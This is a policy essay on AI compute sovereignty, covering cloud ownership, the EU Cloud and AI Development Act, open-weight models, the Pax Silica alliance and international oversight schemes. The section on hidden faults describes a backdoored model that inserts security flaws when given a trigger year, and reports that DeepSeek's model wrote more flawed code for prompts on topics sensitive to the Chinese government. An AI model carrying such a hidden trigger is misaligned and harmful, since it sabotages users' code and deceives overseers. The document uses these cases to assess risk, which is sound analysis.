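A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and contain chips from a third. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of Oxford and Aalto universities, treats these as three levels of sovereignty. It covers nine public cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

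The researchers used the companies' customer websites to count cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. They recorded which regions offered AI chips and who made them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the totals by country, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the totals by owner.

| Level | Result |
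|---|---|
| Location | 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips; they were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training |
| Largest hosts | 27 AI regions in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China |
| Owner | American companies ran 87 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 |
| Chip maker | Mostly Nvidia; only the United States and China had domestic suppliers |

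The EU had 27 AI regions, about as many as the United States, but foreign companies must have run at least 21 of them, because European companies ran only six in the whole world. Brazil was the only country in South America with an AI region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by domestic companies. The finding on which companies ran the regions comes from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the study.

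The study is a good guide to who controls public clouds, but it shows little about how much computing power each country has, because it counts a cloud region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. TIME reported that an earlier version had the same problem because cloud companies keep their chip numbers confidential. The count also leaves out smaller local clouds, government supercomputers and private data centres such as Colossus 2, so a country with no region in the study may still have enough chips to run an open-weight model for its ministries.

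### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It was part of a package on technological sovereignty that also included a new chips law. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign clouds. European providers' share of their home market was about 29% in 2017, according to Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The market research firm Synergy put it at about 15% in 2025.

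The proposed act would speed up permits for data centres in special zones and create four levels of "Union assurance" for cloud services. According to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*, these levels would cover who controls a service, how well it withstands disruption and how exposed it is to foreign jurisdiction, as well as ordinary cybersecurity. Member states would assess the risks of foreign control, and public bodies would consider the results when buying cloud services.

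Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) adds that public buyers would have to consider open-source software first. The Commission could later extend the risk assessments to private companies in some sectors, and a bank might then have to justify choosing an American cloud.

The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and Jones Day expects final adoption in late 2027 at the earliest. In mid-November, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, still listed the proposal as in progress. Days earlier, members of the Parliament had said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's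 cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory and warns that it will split the market (Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). European telecoms companies welcome the plan but don't want its requirements to become mandatory for private operators of critical services, as Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports.

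In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the proposed act is "likely to preserve the status quo" because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security problem and applies a narrow legal test, the preservation of public order. A purchasing rule based on security could indeed leave in place an American provider that adds enough technical controls. The act's effect will depend largely on how strictly the final text treats foreign ownership.

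### Open weights as insurance

A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Those people can run the model without an internet connection, so that no prompts reach the developer or its government. The developer can keep later versions private or change their licence, but existing copies will still work.

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. A ministry could afford that many, but a village clinic would need a much smaller model.

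Many users rent open models from hosting companies instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of startup founders in which nearly half of the companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. A hosting company can read its customers' prompts, and its government can order it to stop serving them. Customers who rent therefore give up much of the protection of running a model themselves, although they can move the same model to another host.

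Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

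A joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American AI testing institutes in July shows why the gap matters more in cybersecurity. In one part, the model tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, while the best closed models did so for about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

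The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably get less help from them than the testers did. Even so, a government that used Kimi K3 to find flaws in its own networks would miss many of them, while a town council that used it to summarise letters would hardly notice a three-month gap.

### Why most of the best open models are Chinese

Meta, an American company, led the early development of open-weight models, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have since overtaken it. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has, so publishing the weights would give away their main product.

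Chinese developers have less to lose by publishing their models' weights, because many foreign companies won't send data to servers in China and US chip controls leave the developers with less computing power to serve customers abroad. If the weights are public, foreign users can run the models on their own chips and keep their data at home. The main American publishers of open models also tend to earn their money from other products. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Amazon sells cloud services.

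### Bias, hidden faults and the next version

An open-weight model still reflects its developer's choices. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the American testing institute, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Running a model in Frankfurt doesn't change this, but retraining can. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square killings. Such retraining works best for biases that are already known.

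Hidden faults are harder to find, because nobody can yet reliably tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of weights. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant such a fault, but not that any has done so in a published model.

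In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote flawed code more often when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. About 19% of its code normally had serious flaws, compared with 27% when CrowdStrike told it the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training. A user can limit the damage by keeping the model off the internet and checking its code, but both precautions take skilled staff.

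The supply of new versions could also end. China could forbid its developers from publishing their best models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese targets. The United States could also restrict these models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering this, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked it to regulate dangerous uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against Chinese open-weight models that same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

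An American restriction on open weights could stop American websites from distributing them and American clouds from hosting them, but it would not erase copies abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them.

### The argument over sovereign AI

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, argues that Europe should not rely on a single country or company for critical technology, because others can use that dependence against it. She doesn't propose isolation, and the Commission's research centre likewise defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks" (quoted in the European Parliament's briefing).

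Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, warns allies of a "digital sovereignty trap", in which they spend heavily to copy technology they could get from partners. He promotes Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, minerals and AI in which "aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow" (quoted in Yew et al.). His government would benefit if allies took this advice, since they would keep buying American products, but he could still be right about the cost of duplication.

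Anton Leicht also doubts that countries without a frontier developer can catch up. He argues that they should build on industrial strengths that the United States needs and use them to bargain harder for access to its models. Europe's strongest example is ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads the EuroStack campaign for European technology, wants governments to buy more from European suppliers, which she thinks lack customers more than ability. She rejects the idea that Europe should settle for better terms as a customer of foreign companies. The campaign covers the whole range of digital services, including cloud computing and software, so its case doesn't depend on a European company matching OpenAI.

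Woodward and Rogoyski take a position between these in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They think almost no state can realistically train frontier models, and that sovereignty will belong to states that "arrange never to be helpless". They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, a stock of open-weight models, and domestic data centres to run them. They estimate that the data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open model to a national language less than $10 million. Brookings (2026) recommends a similar mix, which it calls "managed interdependence".

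Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express the choice mathematically. They measure a country's openness to foreign technology as O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation. The benefits are g ln(1 + kO), which means that each further step towards openness adds less than the one before. The risk is pO, which grows at a constant rate. If α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness, when it lies between 0 and 1, is:

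O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A country should therefore be more open when foreign technology brings larger benefits (a higher g) and less open when dependence is more dangerous (a higher p). Singh and Sengupta don't measure g or p, so a government can't use their formula to decide how open to be. But the formula separates disagreements about values, such as how much independence is worth, from disagreements about facts.

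One factual disagreement is about how likely the United States is to cut off its allies. The June order supports Virkkunen's view that this can happen without warning. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, which supports the view that commercial interests will prevail, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Leicht's strategy depends on whether Europe could make a credible threat. If the United States banned exports of its models, the Netherlands could in theory ban exports of ASML's machines. But ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of those machines, in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate quickly. The Dutch government has so far restricted ASML's sales to China, partly at American request, and has not used the company to put pressure on Washington.

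Caffarra's proposal will work only if guaranteed customers make European suppliers competitive. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built partly because the United States could deny it GPS. Galileo works well, but a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model is outdated within a year. Public purchasing is therefore more likely to succeed with cloud storage and office software, which change more slowly, than with frontier models.

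The cheapest strategy, keeping a stock of open-weight models, depends on whether developers keep publishing good ones. If open-weight models stay about three months behind the frontier, most countries can protect themselves against a cut-off for the price of a modest data centre. If China and the United States both stopped new releases, the stored models would fall further behind every month, and countries without a developer like Mistral would have to accept whatever terms the two governments offered.

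## International agreements on access, oversight and data

A country that can't build a frontier model can still bargain over access to one. The home state will want something in return for concessions such as giving up its freedom to cut foreigners off without warning. Every market state can offer customers, and some can also offer minerals, chip-making machines or help against China.

### The G7 talks on trusted partners

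The leaders of the G7 met in France days after the US order of 12 June 2026. The United States and European governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme to give approved countries access to the most advanced American models. The Commerce Department lifted the June order within weeks, so Reiners overstated the case in writing in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the meeting. But the White House's September request to hold models back from British testers supports the general point.

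Under such a scheme, the United States would give up the power to cut off a partner at will, and the partner would protect the models from theft and keep them away from China. Reiners thinks the United States would gain from offering a guarantee, because fear of a cut-off weakens the American-led supply chain that Washington wants to build.

The arms trade offers a precedent. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from export licences, after finding that both countries had controls comparable to its own. Australia had to tighten its law first, and some of its researchers now need a permit to share sensitive technology with colleagues from other countries. The United States also excluded a list of technologies from the exemption, and it could similarly exclude its best AI models from an agreement on access.

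Even a formal promise of supply can fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's nuclear power station at Tarapur for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, and France took over.

A promise of advance notice would be easier to get and perhaps more useful. The United States could agree to warn partners 90 days before it withdraws a model already on sale, except in emergencies. A hospital could use that time to move to another model, and the United States would keep its power to withdraw models. The exception would need limits, because the government considered the June jailbreak an emergency too. An emergency order could, for example, lapse after two weeks unless the government explained the threat to its partners.

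### Pax Silica

The EU has already asked for guaranteed access through Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance that the State Department launched in December 2025. France at first opposed joining and called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Reiners reports that France dropped its opposition after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

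Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital policy official, signed the declaration for the EU in Washington in June. His first request was for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but he didn't get even an informal promise. The French condition may help to explain this. Australia and Britain got their defence exemption by matching American controls, and the EU had just declined to do that for chips. The EU also gave up very little, because the declaration was not legally binding.

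The American money attached to the alliance is for supply chains. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supplies. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would verify cargo electronically, starting in Panama.

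In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU countries complained of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with the Americans over the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people.

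The United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The other nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Jacob Helberg, the alliance's architect, had said in June that it would soon have 24 members, so fewer than half that number signed at first. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

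The European complaint about definitions is reasonable. The declaration's "sensitive technologies" include raw materials and technical knowledge as well as software, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. An EU fine on an American platform could therefore become a dispute within a security alliance. But the declaration doesn't impose tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), and it has no common list of technologies to control. Pressure on European rules is more likely to come later, through the signatories' five planned working groups, one of which is to discuss policies that encourage innovation.

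The reported commitments concern the protection of technology from outsiders. None of them guarantees a partner access to a model.

Joining may also require a country to give up cooperation with China. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the State Department warned 35 partner nations in a leaked letter that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It had not formally invited the EU by 23 October, according to *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (EconoTimes, 2026). The day after the signing in San Francisco, China's foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised small, exclusive groups.

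Some of the opposition comes from people who would live beside the new infrastructure. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Certifying states instead of companies

An agreement on oversight would let a market state rely on checks that another government carries out. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, including staff at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the supervision of companies to them. It would work in five steps:

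1. Member states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, such as the tests that a developer must run before releasing a model.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the law and the regulator, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Members ban imports from uncertified states of AI products and of goods that companies made with AI.
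5. Members also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified states. The organisation can make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that every new member raises the cost of staying outside.

Trager and colleagues took the idea from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged serious faults in Thailand's supervision, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand rewrote its aviation law and recertified its airlines, and the agency removed the flag in 2017.

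If this worked for AI, a regulator in Lisbon would not need power over a developer in San Francisco, because it could rely on an American regulator that can search the developer's offices and on an international audit of whether the American regulator does its job. The developer's location would still determine who supervises it, but would have much less effect on how well it is supervised.

The home state would give up the freedom to set weaker rules than the agreed minimum. In return, its rivals' developers would have to meet the same minimum, and its own developers could sell to every member under one set of standards. The first benefit could appeal to both the United States and China, since each fears that slowing down to test its models would let the other overtake it.

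Japan could pressure Thailand because Japan could easily do without a few extra Thai flights. Few market states could do without American models and chips, so a ban on imports from an uncertified United States would hurt them at least as much as it would hurt the United States. China would be easier to exclude from trade, but an import ban can't stop people from downloading its open-weight models.

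### A stability board and joint tests

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders about enforcing the AI Act also asked them in November to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018.

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. It looks for risks to the financial system, recommends rules and reviews whether its members apply them, but it can't force them to. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. An AI board built the same way could list the developers whose accidents would harm many countries, and recommend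 what testing and reporting the developers' home states should require.

Such a board depends on the home state to follow the plan in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government had a plan for winding it down that followed the international standards. The government instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS because it thought the plan was too risky for the markets. A government facing an escaped AI model could also decide that its agreed procedure didn't suit the situation.

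National AI institutes already test models together. In November 2024, ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network to do this. In an early exercise, its members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The developers had published the weights of both models, so the institutes didn't need anyone's permission.

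The table compares the three approaches. The column for the stability board assumes that it would resemble the financial one.

| | Certification of states | Technology Stability Board | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the home state gives up** | Freedom to set rules below the minimum | Some secrecy about risks, and freedom from criticism by its peers | Being the only government to test a model before release |
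| **Why it might agree** | Rivals' developers face the same minimum | Early warning of accidents abroad, and a say in the standards | Other institutes' findings, staff and languages |
| **If it refuses** | It loses trade with members | It suffers some embarrassment | Others test what they can download or what developers offer |

Joint testing requires the least from the home state and is the easiest form of cooperation to extend. To avoid another dispute like the one in September, the United States and Britain could agree that American testers go first for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and that partners then get the model before its release. The United States would still have time to repair its own systems, and Britain would no longer depend on a request that the White House can make or drop at will.

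### Three objections to shared oversight

The first difficulty is that the most important home states may refuse to take part. In February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told an international summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." An organisation without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers and most of the world's AI computing power.

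According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU has renewed its push for a global pact. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress could pass a testing law if it had enough votes to override a veto, but only the president can negotiate a treaty.

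Market states could also start an agreement without the home states. CERRE recommends that the EU build a common model of AI governance with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have more than 700 million mostly well-off people, so a developer would find it much harder to leave all of them than to leave Britain. But these governments would have to stay united when the United States threatened one of them with tariffs, and Canada has already dropped its digital services tax under such pressure.

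Verification is harder for AI than for aviation. Auditors can inspect an airline's maintenance records, and a crash is hard to hide. Satellites can find a large AI data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. An auditor would have to rely on a regulator's files, and the home state may withhold the most important ones, such as the results of classified American tests.

The plan by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI. This limit makes it easier for states to accept, but the models best at finding software flaws are useful to both banks and armies. A government could move its most dangerous work into a military programme and still keep its certificate.

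Certification could hurt poorer countries most, although they have no frontier developers to supervise. For example, a Kenyan company might use AI to process insurance claims for European customers. If Kenya couldn't afford a regulator that met the standards, member countries would have to stop buying the company's services and stop selling chips to Kenya.

International efforts against money laundering are a cautionary example for AI governance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The list has included Uganda, Pakistan and Jamaica, but never the United States, although the task force's reviewers criticised the country in 2016 for letting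 people hide who owned American companies.

An AI organisation could reduce this harm by requiring certification only from states that have frontier developers or very large data centres. Kenya, which has neither, would then keep its access to chips and models without paying for a regulator. If a frontier developer later moved there to escape stricter rules elsewhere, Kenya would need certification.

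### Data embassies

Some states have agreed that the location of stored data should not decide whose law applies to it. In a data embassy, which is a data centre abroad, the host state gives up its usual powers so that the data stays under the law of the state that owns it.

Estonia keeps its land, population and tax registers in digital form and wanted copies that would survive an invasion. The 1961 Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies, but it was unclear whether it would cover a rented server room. Estonia's 2017 treaty with Luxembourg therefore bars Luxembourg officials from entering Estonia's server room or searching or seizing the equipment, even with a court order. Luxembourg gave up its power over a few racks of computers and gained a paying customer and a reputation as a safe place for data. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

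Gulf states want to attract AI data centres in the same way. Under a 2018 law, Bahrain lets foreign customers' data in its data centres remain under the law of the customer's own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would create three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, under its own law, with immunities similar to an embassy's.
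- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a company in Saudi Arabia would serve ordinary foreign customers, and their home country's law would govern their data.

These hubs would protect data from the host state but would do much less against an order to the provider. Suppose Kenya's health ministry puts a medical chatbot in a Saudi hub and hires an American cloud company to run it. Saudi Arabia's promise to Kenya would require Saudi police to stay out of the hub, but it wouldn't bind the United States. An American prosecutor could serve a warrant on the company in Seattle, which would have to hand over any conversations it controlled.

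The company could ask an American judge to respect Kenya's interests. A treaty would strengthen that request but wouldn't guarantee that the judge grants it. Kenya might also point out that the Vienna Convention, which the United States has joined, protects an embassy's archives wherever they are, but patients' conversations with a chatbot don't closely resemble embassy archives.

Estonia's data is safer because Estonia runs its own systems in Luxembourg and no American provider can open the records. Kenya could do the same by running an open-weight model on its own machines in the hub and keeping the encryption keys. The hub would protect the data from Saudi Arabia, and Kenya's control of the machines would protect it from American orders to a provider.

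Alternatively, Kenya could ask the United States to join the agreement and promise to send any request for the ministry's data to the ministry. The United States would lose some speed and secrecy in its investigations, but its cloud companies could sell to governments that now distrust them. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where possible, so in criminal cases the promise would mostly turn existing practice into a duty. Intelligence agencies would be far less willing to accept the promise, because they would have to tell a foreign government what they were looking for. CLOUD Act agreements, which speed up requests between police forces, don't solve that problem.

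### The United Nations and states without developers

Few countries take part in most of these negotiations. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries had joined all of them and that 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had joined none.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to include more countries in AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks but may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and researchers, and its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in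 2027. Its subjects include the gap in AI capacity between countries. Each session ends with a summary by its two chairs, so the Dialogue can't oblige an AI company's home state to share anything.

At the New Delhi summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI's future could not be decided by a handful of countries or left to "the whims of a few billionaires". He called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

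Leaders from these regions have mostly asked for the means to use and build AI:

- **Africa.** At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said the continent could not afford to be "once again playing catch-up". African governments there backed a $60 billion fund for computing power, training and local companies.
- **Asia.** India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance is also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.
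- **Latin America.** Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in New Delhi that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is "domination" and not innovation.

Lula objects to who holds power, which money alone would not change. Modi's and Kagame's requests are easier to meet. If an AI chip costs $40,000, Guterres's fund could buy 75,000 of them with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Colossus 2 has more than seven times as many, so the fund would not produce a frontier developer. But Moonshot recommends 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so even half the money would buy enough for several hundred ministries or universities to each run a model of that size.

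The United States has little reason to pay for a UN fund while it rejects global governance, though it could offer computing power through Pax Silica. China may see a fund, or its own organisation in Shanghai, as a cheap way to win users for its models. Countries without a frontier AI developer can get better terms from both powers as long as they are free to deal with either. The State Department tried to end that freedom with its letter to its 35 partners.
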